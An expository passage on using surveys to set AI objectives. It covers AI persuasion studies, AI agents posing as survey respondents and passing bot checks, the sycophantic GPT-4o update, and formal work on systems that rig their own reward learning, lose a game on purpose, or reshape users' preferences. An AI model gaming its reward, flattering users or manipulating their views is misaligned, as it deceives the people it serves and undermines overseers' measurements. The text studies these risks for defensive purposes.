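When the researchers contacted 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a fifth of respondents had had such a conversation, the average answer would be about 2.6 points higher immediately afterwards but only 0.4 points higher months later. A system that both talks to people and decides when to survey them could therefore get most of the benefit of persuasion by surveying them soon after the conversation, even if the effect didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the long-term effect may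 depend on how often people talk to AI, and many people do so every day.

The researchers had told these AI systems to persuade, so the experiments are evidence about deliberate influence. They don't show that a system trained on survey answers would learn to do the same. An AI system can also influence users who have asked it for something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and their answers to a survey afterwards.

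A developer can estimate such effects by withholding the system from a randomly chosen group and comparing its survey answers with everyone else's. This gets harder as the system spreads, because people without access still talk to people who have it, and eventually few people may be without access. Surveying people before they first use the system records their earlier views, but that record goes out of date.

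The answer a person gave before talking to the system isn't necessarily better than the one they gave afterward. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could leave people better informed if its claims were accurate. If someone changed their mind because they heard a true and relevant fact, there is a good case for counting the new answer. One way to identify such cases would be to check the claims each person heard, tell them which were false, and ask the question again.

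### Who fills in the survey

Some survey respondents may be AI agents rather than people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income, education and home state. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch inattentive respondents and simple bots.

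A single added instruction biased the agent's answers. When asked about the 2028 presidential election, it chose the Republican in 38.3% of trials without such an instruction, 97.3% when told to favour Republicans and 1% when told to favour Democrats. It still reported its assigned party membership, so weighting the sample by party wouldn't have removed the bias.

Close polls need very few fake answers to change the leader. If $n$ real people have answered and one candidate leads by a fraction $L$ of them, adding $k$ fake votes for the other candidate reverses the result when

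$$k > nL$$

In a poll of 1,600 respondents with a lead of one percentage point, adding 17 fake respondents who favor the trailing candidate is enough to reverse the lead. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have reversed who was ahead.

The results of questionnaires with few answers are even easier to manipulate. A video on Kuaishou with a million views might collect 100 answers, 40 of them positive. Its creator would have an obvious motive to add 20 more positive answers, which would raise the positive share from 40% to 50%. But because the app offers the form on only one view in 200, a fake account would need about 4,000 views to get 20 chances to answer. Choosing respondents at random therefore makes manipulation harder, as well as being good sampling practice. Westwood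 similarly expects surveys that anyone can join to be most at risk, and those that select people by random phone numbers or home addresses to be safe.

The agent could also distort results without being told to. When Westwood ran it through replications of earlier political science experiments, it usually guessed the researcher's hypothesis and could produce answers that confirmed it. A developer who tests a new chatbot on such respondents may get the result implied by the questionnaire.

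How often this happens is in dispute. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, of which fewer than 1% seemed to come from a machine. On a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 16% of 400 responses did. The suspicious responses were mostly of low quality, which suggests they came from older scripted bots rather than chatbots, because the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly all measures.

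Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, paid for the study and made the detection tool. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results, because the company hasn't let them use the tool. In Prolific's own test, the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the responses the tool flagged at the 12 companies might all have come from people. The tool's success with five known types of AI agent doesn't show how well it would detect one designed to avoid it.

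Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object instead that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey once someone gives it the link. To affect most commercial surveys, the agent would also need an account with a believable history and would have to evade companies' checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys. They add that Westwood has not released the code, so others can't test the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but they are right to distinguish completing a survey from gaining access to it. Westwood partly concedes this, noting that an attacker would need both accounts and invitations.

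People still seem to be a larger source of bad data than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman traced many apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. Some bad data also comes from genuine respondents who use AI assistants. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of people recruited through Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

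The last of these figures may be the most worrying for a chatbot developer. A rater who asks a chatbot to explain why one reply is better than another adds a model's assessment to data that the developer takes for human judgement. If the rater uses the model under evaluation, that model's output helps shape its own objective, though nobody intended this. Identity checks wouldn't help, because the rater is who they say they are. Rothschild and colleagues note that researchers have tested ways of detecting and reducing this use of chatbots, and a developer could also rely less on written answers.

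### What pleases people while they rate

The best-documented case in which training rewarded such an influence is from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

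The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the company's main reward signal.

A small addition can have this effect suddenly. Suppose the total reward is

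$$R = (1-w)M + wT$$

where $M$ is the main reward, $T$ the reward from users' thumbs, and $w$ the weight on the thumbs. If a flattering remark costs one point under $M$ but earns two under $T$, it lowers the total while $w$ is below one third and raises it above that. These numbers are invented, but they show how a slightly larger weight can turn a behaviour from one that training discourages into one that it encourages.

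A thumbs-up records what pleased someone at the time. A person about to send a furious email may welcome a reply that says their anger is justified, then regret the email the next morning. Training makes the replies that people liked more frequent, so a model can learn to give such replies without any intent to mislead. Similarly, the model trained on the PRISM ratings became more sycophantic, and people still preferred it.

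OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers had focused on tone and style and had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy. Some of them thought the model was slightly "off", but users in a trial comparing the new version with the old one had rated it well, and the company released it. Those ratings had much the same weakness as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, because people who like flattery in training data will probably like it in a trial too. Flattery was less likely to influence the testers' concerns, but the company gave those concerns less weight.

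OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with the furious email, since people can report their regret. But it also gives the system longer to affect what users think. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot's approval might report being very satisfied with it after a year. Users who become unhappy enough to leave, meanwhile, won't be surveyed.

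Developers can also ask people other than the user. These readers are less likely to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else, though they know less about what the user needed. Flattery has less influence on answers to more specific questions, such as whether the advice was accurate, and developers can check some of those answers. Keeping at least one measure out of training also helps. In this case, the warning came from users' complaints, which the update had not been trained to reduce.

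### When the owner benefits from the answers

All of these remedies depend on an owner who wants an accurate result, but people and institutions often want a favorable one when a survey is used to judge them. For this reason, the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer objected to making national happiness an official target. They argued that once a government's success depends on the figure, the government has an incentive to influence how it is produced, and citizens have an incentive to misreport their happiness to influence policy.

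Respondents may also share the institution's interest in high ratings. In a recording from 2008, staff at Kingston University in London told psychology students to give good ratings in the National Student Survey, because employers would think less of their degrees if the university did badly. The body that funded English universities removed the department from that year's results. The students had learned what their answers were for, and weren't necessarily lying about anything important to them. A chatbot's users may also answer with the result in mind if they think their ratings will bring back a feature they like.

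In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considers how the designers of an AI system could manipulate the measurement of society's values while claiming to follow them. He explains that a designer has to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and that each decision allows manipulation. Designers can leave out groups likely to disagree, ask loaded questions, or count some people's answers more than others'. Inverse propensity weighting would make the last of these easy to hide, because it gives people unequal weights for a legitimate reason and few outsiders could check the probabilities behind the weights.

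GCRI uses the ballot from the 1938 referendum on Germany's annexation of Austria to illustrate the problem. The ballot had a larger circle for "yes" than for "no". The Nazis had also barred Jews from voting, and they announced 99.7% support in Austria. Exclusion and fear must have mattered far more than the size of the circles. A developer checking a survey for bias should first consider who was able to answer and what they risked by answering honestly, and then the layout.

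Baum's argument also covers outsiders, who might pressure the designers or feed a learning system misleading data, as Westwood's fake respondents would. He doesn't think all manipulation is bad. The campaign for women's suffrage deliberately changed whose votes counted, and few people now regret it. A rule against ever changing who takes part in a survey, or how it works, would have protected the earlier arrangement. Baum therefore thinks developers need ethical arguments to judge which changes are improvements, and governance to enforce those judgments. He also leaves open whether AI systems should take their ethics from society's combined values at all, given the many ways to manipulate those values.

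## When a system can steer what it learns

Developers usually collect survey answers first and train a system on them afterwards. If a system instead keeps surveying people while it acts on their answers, its actions can affect which objective it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this gives a system a reason to interfere with its own learning. They don't discuss surveys, but their definitions apply to any procedure that turns answers into an objective.

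### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A *history*, $h$, is the complete record of what a system did and what it observed. A *reward function*, $R$, gives every history a score. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process, $\rho$, as a rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability for each history:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

For a survey, the history includes what the system asked, whom it asked, when, and what they answered. The rule includes the statistical model that turns those answers into an objective.

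The system acts according to a policy, $\pi$. It doesn't know exactly what its environment is like, so it starts with a prior, $\xi$, which gives a probability to each possible environment, $\mu$. The objective it can expect to learn is

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

The expected reward function under policy $\pi$ is the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by how likely the system is to learn it under $\pi$. The learning process is *unriggable* if this average is the same under every policy, both at the start and from any later point, given what the system has seen by then. Otherwise the process is *riggable*, and the system's choice of actions can, on average, push its objective in one direction.

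A stricter condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. This requires a second rule, $\eta$, that settles the objective from the environment alone, so that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of each objective in a given environment, and the system's actions don't appear in it. The second is the probability of that environment, given what the system has seen. The system may collect good or bad evidence, but it can't change what the evidence is about.

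Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If a system could predict that new evidence would favour one objective, its current beliefs should already favour that objective, so it cannot shift the average learned objective by choosing how to collect the evidence.

### One survey, two possible dates

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as a career goal. Banking is the easier goal, so the child will score 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

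A survey can have the same structure. Suppose a video app has to decide whether to aim for entertaining videos or informative ones. It can survey its users once, on Friday evening or on Monday morning, and the majority's answer becomes its objective. The app is good at finding entertaining videos, so it will score 10 if the objective is entertainment and 1 if the objective is information. What the app does depends on what it knows about the two surveys:

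| What the app knows beforehand | Expected score, Friday | Expected score, Monday | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday's answer would be "entertainment" and Monday's "information" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| Both surveys would give the same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is equally likely to be either, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |

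If the app can already predict how people's answers will differ between the days, it will ask on Friday and learn nothing from the answers. By choosing the date, it chooses its own objective. It could do the same by choosing between two wordings, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording a question can change the reward function an algorithm learns. The poll about communist journalists, in which question order reversed the majority, is a real example of answers that differ predictably.

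Which way the app steers depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. Its 10 points for entertainment and 1 point for information come from different scales, and the survey provides no way to convert between them. If the designers had multiplied the information scale by 20, the app would have asked on Monday.

If the two surveys always give the same answers, the app learns the same thing about users on either day, so it has no incentive to favor one date over the other.

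If the answers are independent and the app can't predict either of them, neither date makes entertainment more likely. But the date can still decide the outcome. Suppose Friday's users would say "entertainment" and Monday's would say "information". The app will be certain that its objective is entertainment if it asks on Friday, and certain that it is information if it asks on Monday. For the process to be uninfluenceable, one of these would have to be the correct objective in that environment whichever day the app chose, so the other survey would give the wrong result.

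The process is unriggable here only because the app has no information about how users' preferences differ by day. If a small pilot survey suggested that Friday's users lean towards entertainment, the process would be riggable from then on. A company with detailed records of its users will usually know at least that much.

### Accepting a loss in order to steer

A system that can't shift its expected objective may still be able to do something perverse. Armstrong and colleagues describe a system about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white and scores a point if white wins, or plays black and scores a point if black wins. Before the toss, the system can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it scores a point when it loses.

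Swapping leaves the expected objective unchanged, because the system is still equally likely to score for a white win or a black win. But after a swap it always scores when its opponent wins. Losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the system swaps and then plays to lose.

Something similar could happen with a survey. Suppose a fitness app asks each new user whether they want to gain or lose weight, and half choose each. People who want to lose weight tend to gain it, and people who want to gain weight struggle to. If the app could swap the labels on the two buttons, it would still expect to record half its users under each goal, but its task would be easy because it would be helping each user do the opposite of what they wanted. A developer who checked only the overall share of each answer wouldn't notice.

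A riggable process can have a stranger result, in which the system accepts a loss under every objective it might learn. Return to the video app that knows Friday's answer will be "entertainment" and Monday's "information". Suppose that surveying people on Friday evening annoys them, which costs the app 1 point whatever its objective turns out to be:

| | Score if the objective is entertainment | Score if the objective is information |
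|---|---|---|
| Ask on Friday | **9** | 0 |
| Ask on Monday | 10 | **1** |

Asking on Monday is better under both objectives. But asking on Friday leads to the entertainment objective and a score of 9, while asking on Monday leads to the information objective and a score of 1 (the figures in bold). The app therefore asks on Friday, which annoys its users and has no benefit under either objective.

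Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind if it maximises its expected score. They also prove that for every riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions would make the best policy accept such a loss, even with the learning itself unchanged. Not every riggable system does so with the reward functions it actually has. In the original version of the survey, for example, where Friday costs nothing extra, the app steers without any such loss.

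The rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable also has a proven partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected objective after every history, so the two lead to the same behaviour.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. For the app with two independent surveys, the construction would assign these objectives, where $E$ is the reward function for entertainment and $I$ the one for information:

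- $\tfrac32 E - \tfrac12 I$ if both surveys would say "entertainment"
- $\tfrac12 E + \tfrac12 I$ if they would disagree
- $\tfrac32 I - \tfrac12 E$ if both would say "information"

When a Friday survey says "entertainment", either answer is equally likely on Monday, so the expected objective is the average of the first two lines, which is exactly $E$, as before. The app now counts as discovering a fact, but in some environments the supposed fact is that it should be entertaining and avoid being informative, which no user asked for. The theorem shows that the two properties are mathematically close, but it doesn't make an unriggable process safe, and the chess player still loses on purpose.

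### What the survey would have said

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened instead of what did happen. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a system told to maximise whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope in an hour's time. The system can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. If it is told instead to maximise the reward function that *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched the system on, it gains nothing by doing this, because what it writes now doesn't change what would have been there.

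To apply this to a survey, a developer chooses a fixed default policy, $\pi_0$, such as showing videos in the order people uploaded them and surveying users every Monday morning with the same question. The objective is then whatever the survey would have produced under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The formula doesn't include the app's real policy. If the app surveys people on Friday instead, their answers are useful only as evidence about what they would have said on Monday.

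Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot on a small grid, using the banker and doctor example. The robot starts next to some money, which is worth 10 points to a banker, and a stethoscope, which is worth 1 point to a doctor. The father is one step away and the mother two steps away in the other direction. The robot loses 0.1 points with every move. It can ask a parent by moving to their square, or it can go straight to the money or the stethoscope. If it never asks, the standard learning process treats both careers as equally likely to be right.

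The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual version of the robot aims for whatever she would say. The researchers also used her answer as the true objective when they scored the robots. The table shows the average score of each robot's best policy:

| What the parents would say | Standard robot, by its own objective | Standard robot, by the true objective | Counterfactual robot |
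|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both robots know what the mother will say. The counterfactual robot goes straight to the money, while the standard one walks to her and back because only an actual answer can change its objective. In the second row, the standard robot avoids asking because it knows that either parent would say "doctor". It leaves its objective undecided and takes the money, which still counts for half. A survey-driven system might similarly do better by never running a survey whose result it can predict.

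In the third row, the standard robot asks the father because he is nearer, not because his answer would give it an easier goal. Half the time, he disagrees with the mother. Developers may recognise this problem, since the people who are cheapest to survey are often not the ones whose views they want.

The results show that the counterfactual robot pursues its assigned target without trying to change it. They don't establish whether the mother was the right person to ask, because the researchers defined her answer as correct. If the father's answer had been the true one, the same robot would have scored −0.1 in the first row instead of 9.9. Choosing a default policy likewise means choosing survey conditions. A developer who is unsure whether to use Friday or Monday must still pick one, though the system can no longer make that choice.

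Someone also has to estimate how people would have answered in a hypothetical situation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a system can learn to do this if people form and report their answers by the same stable process in that situation as in the real one. An app could then study how people usually answer on Mondays and predict what they would have said this Monday. The prediction is much harder if the default would have left people in circumstances the app has never observed.

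The paper also considers learning directly about what people want, with their answers as evidence, instead of using a hypothetical survey. The designers must then specify how people's answers depend on what they want, including when the system has manipulated those answers. If the designers assume that answers are always roughly sincere, the system may treat a manipulated answer as sincere.

Both approaches may lead a system to ignore corrections that it should accept. Suppose someone uses a chatbot for a month, realises that its confident tone makes them overlook its mistakes, and asks it to sound less sure. They would not have made this request if they had never used the chatbot, so a system that aims at the answer they would have given in that case could disregard it. Armstrong and colleagues also argue that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.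 To prevent all steering, developers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, when they know least about what might go wrong.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a compromise in which the system plans as though its current learning process will never change. It then has no reason to stop people from replacing the process, and they can do so if it begins to ignore them. The system still has a reason to seek information, which can be harmful in itself. The paper gives the example of a system that forcefully interrogates someone to find out what they want.

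### Asking people who haven't used the system

A randomly chosen group without access to the system can reveal how much the system sways opinion. The group's average answer is also a fair estimate of what everyone would have said, on average, without the system, unless the system influences the group through other people.

Suppose the system raises its users' answers by $\delta$ points and everyone else's by a fraction $s$ of that. If the average without the system would have been $m$, the two groups will report

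$$m + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad m + s\delta$$

With an effect of 10 points and a fraction of 0.3, the comparison group's answers are 3 points too high, so comparing the groups gives an estimated effect of only 7 points. A developer can't work out $s$ from these two averages. Withholding the system from whole towns instead of scattered individuals should reduce the problem, but it leaves fewer independent groups to compare.

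Using a real comparison group also makes rigging possible again. The envelope instruction works because nothing the system does can change what would have been written if it had been off. But the system can affect the comparison group's answers, for example by giving its users arguments to repeat to their friends. If the developer trains directly on those answers, the system can gain by influencing them. To avoid this, the developer has to treat the answers as evidence of what people would have said if the system had been off, and correct for any influence the system had on them.

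People without access to a system also lack experience with it. They can say whether they want more political news, but not whether they were satisfied with a video they never saw. Someone who has never used a chatbot may not know what to ask of one. The comparison group's answers therefore leave out both the manipulation and the learning that come with using a system. The group also provides averages, whereas a personal assistant needs an estimate of what one particular user would have wanted. The developer can look at similar people in the group, but they often disagree.

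A comparison group is therefore most useful for broad questions that people can answer without having used the system, and much less useful for learning what experienced users want.

### When the person changes

The counterfactual construction prevents a system from steering its objective, but it doesn't prevent the system from changing people's preferences while pursuing that objective. It also leaves open whether preferences that developed through using the system should ever count toward the objective.

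Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, address both problems by making a person's preferences part of what the system can affect. In the standard model of sequential decisions, called a Markov decision process, an action changes the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, $\theta$, for the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can then change both the world and the person:

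$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a$ is the system's action and $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of what happens next. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same action may earn a high reward in one of a person's cognitive states and a low reward in another. The researchers call this model a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. They measure a system's influence by comparing how a person's cognitive state develops when the system acts with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing.

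In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently doesn't want this and scores it at −100. If it happened, he would want more, and would score each further exposure at 100. Suppose the system has three chances to show him this material, and that leaving him alone scores 0. The total for showing it every time depends on which Bob does the scoring:

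$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Bob at each moment:}&\quad -100 + 100 + 100 = 100\\
\text{Bob at the start:}&\quad -100 - 100 - 100 = -300\\
\text{Bob at the end:}&\quad 100 + 100 + 100 = 300
\end{aligned}
$$

A system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will convert Bob, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial objection. A system that maximises his final judgement has an even stronger incentive to convert him. More accurate surveys would not prevent this, because Bob's answers already match what he thinks when he gives them.

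Only Bob's initial judgement protects him here, and that protection depends on his views when the developer surveys him. If he were already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system would keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Surveying him again later might not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which preferences count:

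| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can keep people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Doesn't count improvements due to the system |
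| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, provided the system hasn't changed how they develop | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic | The person's now, with no regard for later steps | Can reward actions that people later regret |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | One objection can rule out useful help |

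Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use roughly the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it for a long time resembles the initial objective. Carroll and colleagues compare standard chatbot training to the final objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. They also list this training under the myopic objective, presumably because each judgement covers only one reply, so the comparisons are fairly loose.

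The natural-shifts objective is the closest to the counterfactual survey, since it uses the preferences people would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues show that it can still lead a system to change someone for the worse. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. Without the assistant, he would have kept his ambition and rated life as a poet highly, so an assistant with this objective pushes him into that life and keeps him there. The initial objective has the same result.

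Making a system short-sighted can be safer, as in the Bob example, where a system that considers only one step counts the −100 and none of the later gains. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where people have two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after changing to the second. If people score the system higher on average after the change than they ever could before it, maximising real-time satisfaction over a long enough period always favours causing the change.

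Short horizons carry the opposite danger, as clickbait shows. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes people trust the app less, and only a system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A developer who lengthens the horizon to discourage clickbait may therefore give the system more incentive to change users' tastes.

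### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence only when every version of the person would accept it. A policy $\pi$ must do at least as well as inaction by the standards of every cognitive state that the person could reach:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score according to $R_\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy improves on for some versions of the person without being worse for others. A tutor could teach someone algebra under this rule if they would approve both before and after learning it.

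The rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's approach to conflicting choices, which keeps a ranking only if no way of presenting the options reverses it, and it has a similar drawback. Inaction always passes the first test, and in the Bob example no other policy does. The rule also lets preferences that a person may never hold block a policy. Suppose Bob asks for help checking facts. If the system could turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would hate such help, the rule blocks the help, even though the system isn't going to change him that way.

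The researchers acknowledge that the rule may be too cautious for many uses. They suggest that if every useful action fails the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. They also note that the mathematics can't determine which changes are legitimate. The same scores as in Bob's conspiracy example could describe a man who hates exercise, starts exercising because an app pressed him to, and comes to love it. Many people would approve of that change.

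Carroll and colleagues conclude that no objective may be right in every setting, though they note that people often help each other acceptably without one. Their examples are invented and assume that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they will change. The objectives conflict even with this perfect information, which supports their argument, but invented examples don't show how often real systems face conflicts this severe.

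### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) aim to extend this work, but they say that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice. They also say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which is slightly too strong. Inaction always passes the first test, but it fails the second whenever another policy is at least as good for every version of the person and better for one. Their practical objection still holds, because people's possible future selves will often disagree.

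They argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so developers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. In their proposal, a system tries to improve people's estimated well-being but may not exceed certain limits. One limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper commitments. If $D_t$ measures that conflict at time $t$, the system must keep the total below a threshold:

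$$\sum_t \gamma^t D_t \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\gamma$, at most 1, can give later conflicts less weight. A video app that kept someone watching late into the night might satisfy their wish for another video but exceed the limit, because they also want to be rested for work.

Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits is based on whether people, judging by their final preferences, endorse what happened to them. Used alone, this would have the same weakness as the final objective, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion. Protecting him would depend mostly on the proposal's safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs. Someone must also decide how to measure each kind of influence and how much to allow. The approach permits more useful help than ParetoUD does, but only by relying on judgements that ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

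*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) takes a narrower approach by removing the reward for changing people's preferences. A video can raise an app's score directly, because the viewer enjoys it, or indirectly, by changing the viewer's tastes so that later videos please them more. The method trains the system only on effects that don't come from changing those tastes. The app then gains nothing from making viewers easier to please, though it may still do so by accident. To apply the method, a developer has to separate the two effects, which is difficult when the only measure of either is what viewers say.

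Avoiding influence by holding on to someone's earlier preferences has its own risk. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adapt to changing circumstances while a personal assistant pulls them back towards its picture of what they used to value. The picture updates at rate $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull. If circumstances change at a steady speed $v$ and people adapt to them at rate $w$, then leaving out social influence and random variation, the model's equations imply that people's values trail behind by

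$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, people lag five times as far behind as they would without the assistant. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, this ratio falls to 1.4. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. They also describe a "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even though both are out of date.

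These results come from equations and simulations, not from observing people. The model assumes that each situation has a best set of values for people to adapt to, and its assistants never gain by making someone easier to satisfy. Fast updating is therefore safer in the model than it would be for an assistant trained on user satisfaction, which could change a user's preferences and then quickly learn to serve the new ones.

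A developer could ask users which changes in their preferences they approve of. Keswani and colleagues expect people to trust a system more if it follows the preference they themselves consider appropriate. Asking would help in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, where Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. She could say in advance which request it should follow. But her opinion about that may also change, and the assistant may have influenced it.

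In their model, Kanwal and Tran separate what a system does from how it presents information and asks people for their views, and they assign the second to designers and institutions. This suggests a simpler precaution, which is for the developer to fix the wording and date of every survey in advance. The video app can then no longer steer its objective by choosing to ask on Friday, but it can still affect what its users think by Monday.

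## Repeated surveys and retraining

Suppose the video app asks its users the same question every Monday, and its developer retrains it each week on the latest answers. Its training target can change even if the app doesn't plan ahead, because users answer after a week of using a version trained on the previous answers.

### A target that doubles

Let the question be how many news videos people want per hour, and suppose the average answer would be 1 if nobody had used the app. Each news video per hour that the app shows raises the average by 0.5, perhaps because people start following the stories. The developer sets next week's number to the latest average. If $\theta_t$ is the number shown in week $t$, then

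$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5\,\theta_t$$

An app that starts with no news videos will show 1 per hour the next week, then 1.5, then 1.75, and will settle at 2. People then ask for the 2 they already get, so every later survey matches the setting. The target is stable, but it is twice what people would have asked for without the app.

If the uninfluenced average is $m$ and each unit of the setting moves the average by $b$, the sequence settles at

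$$\frac{m}{1-b}$$

provided $b$ lies between −1 and 1. With a dependence of 0.9, the app ends up showing 10 news videos per hour. With a dependence of 1, it shows 1, 2, 3 and so on without settling, and with 1.5 the steps keep growing. A real app would stop at whatever maximum its designers allow. A negative $b$ means that people tire of news as they see more of it. At −0.5 the app settles at two thirds of a video, but at −1 it alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

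### When retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave a general condition under which this kind of loop settles. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that people produce once the developer deploys that model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a data point $z$. Each round of retraining picks the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one:

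$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in $\theta$. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that data points would have to move to turn one into the other. The curvature $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as $\theta$ moves away from its best value. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as $\theta$ or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

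For the news videos, with a loss of $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the distance to the stable setting halves every week, from 2 to 1 to 0.5.

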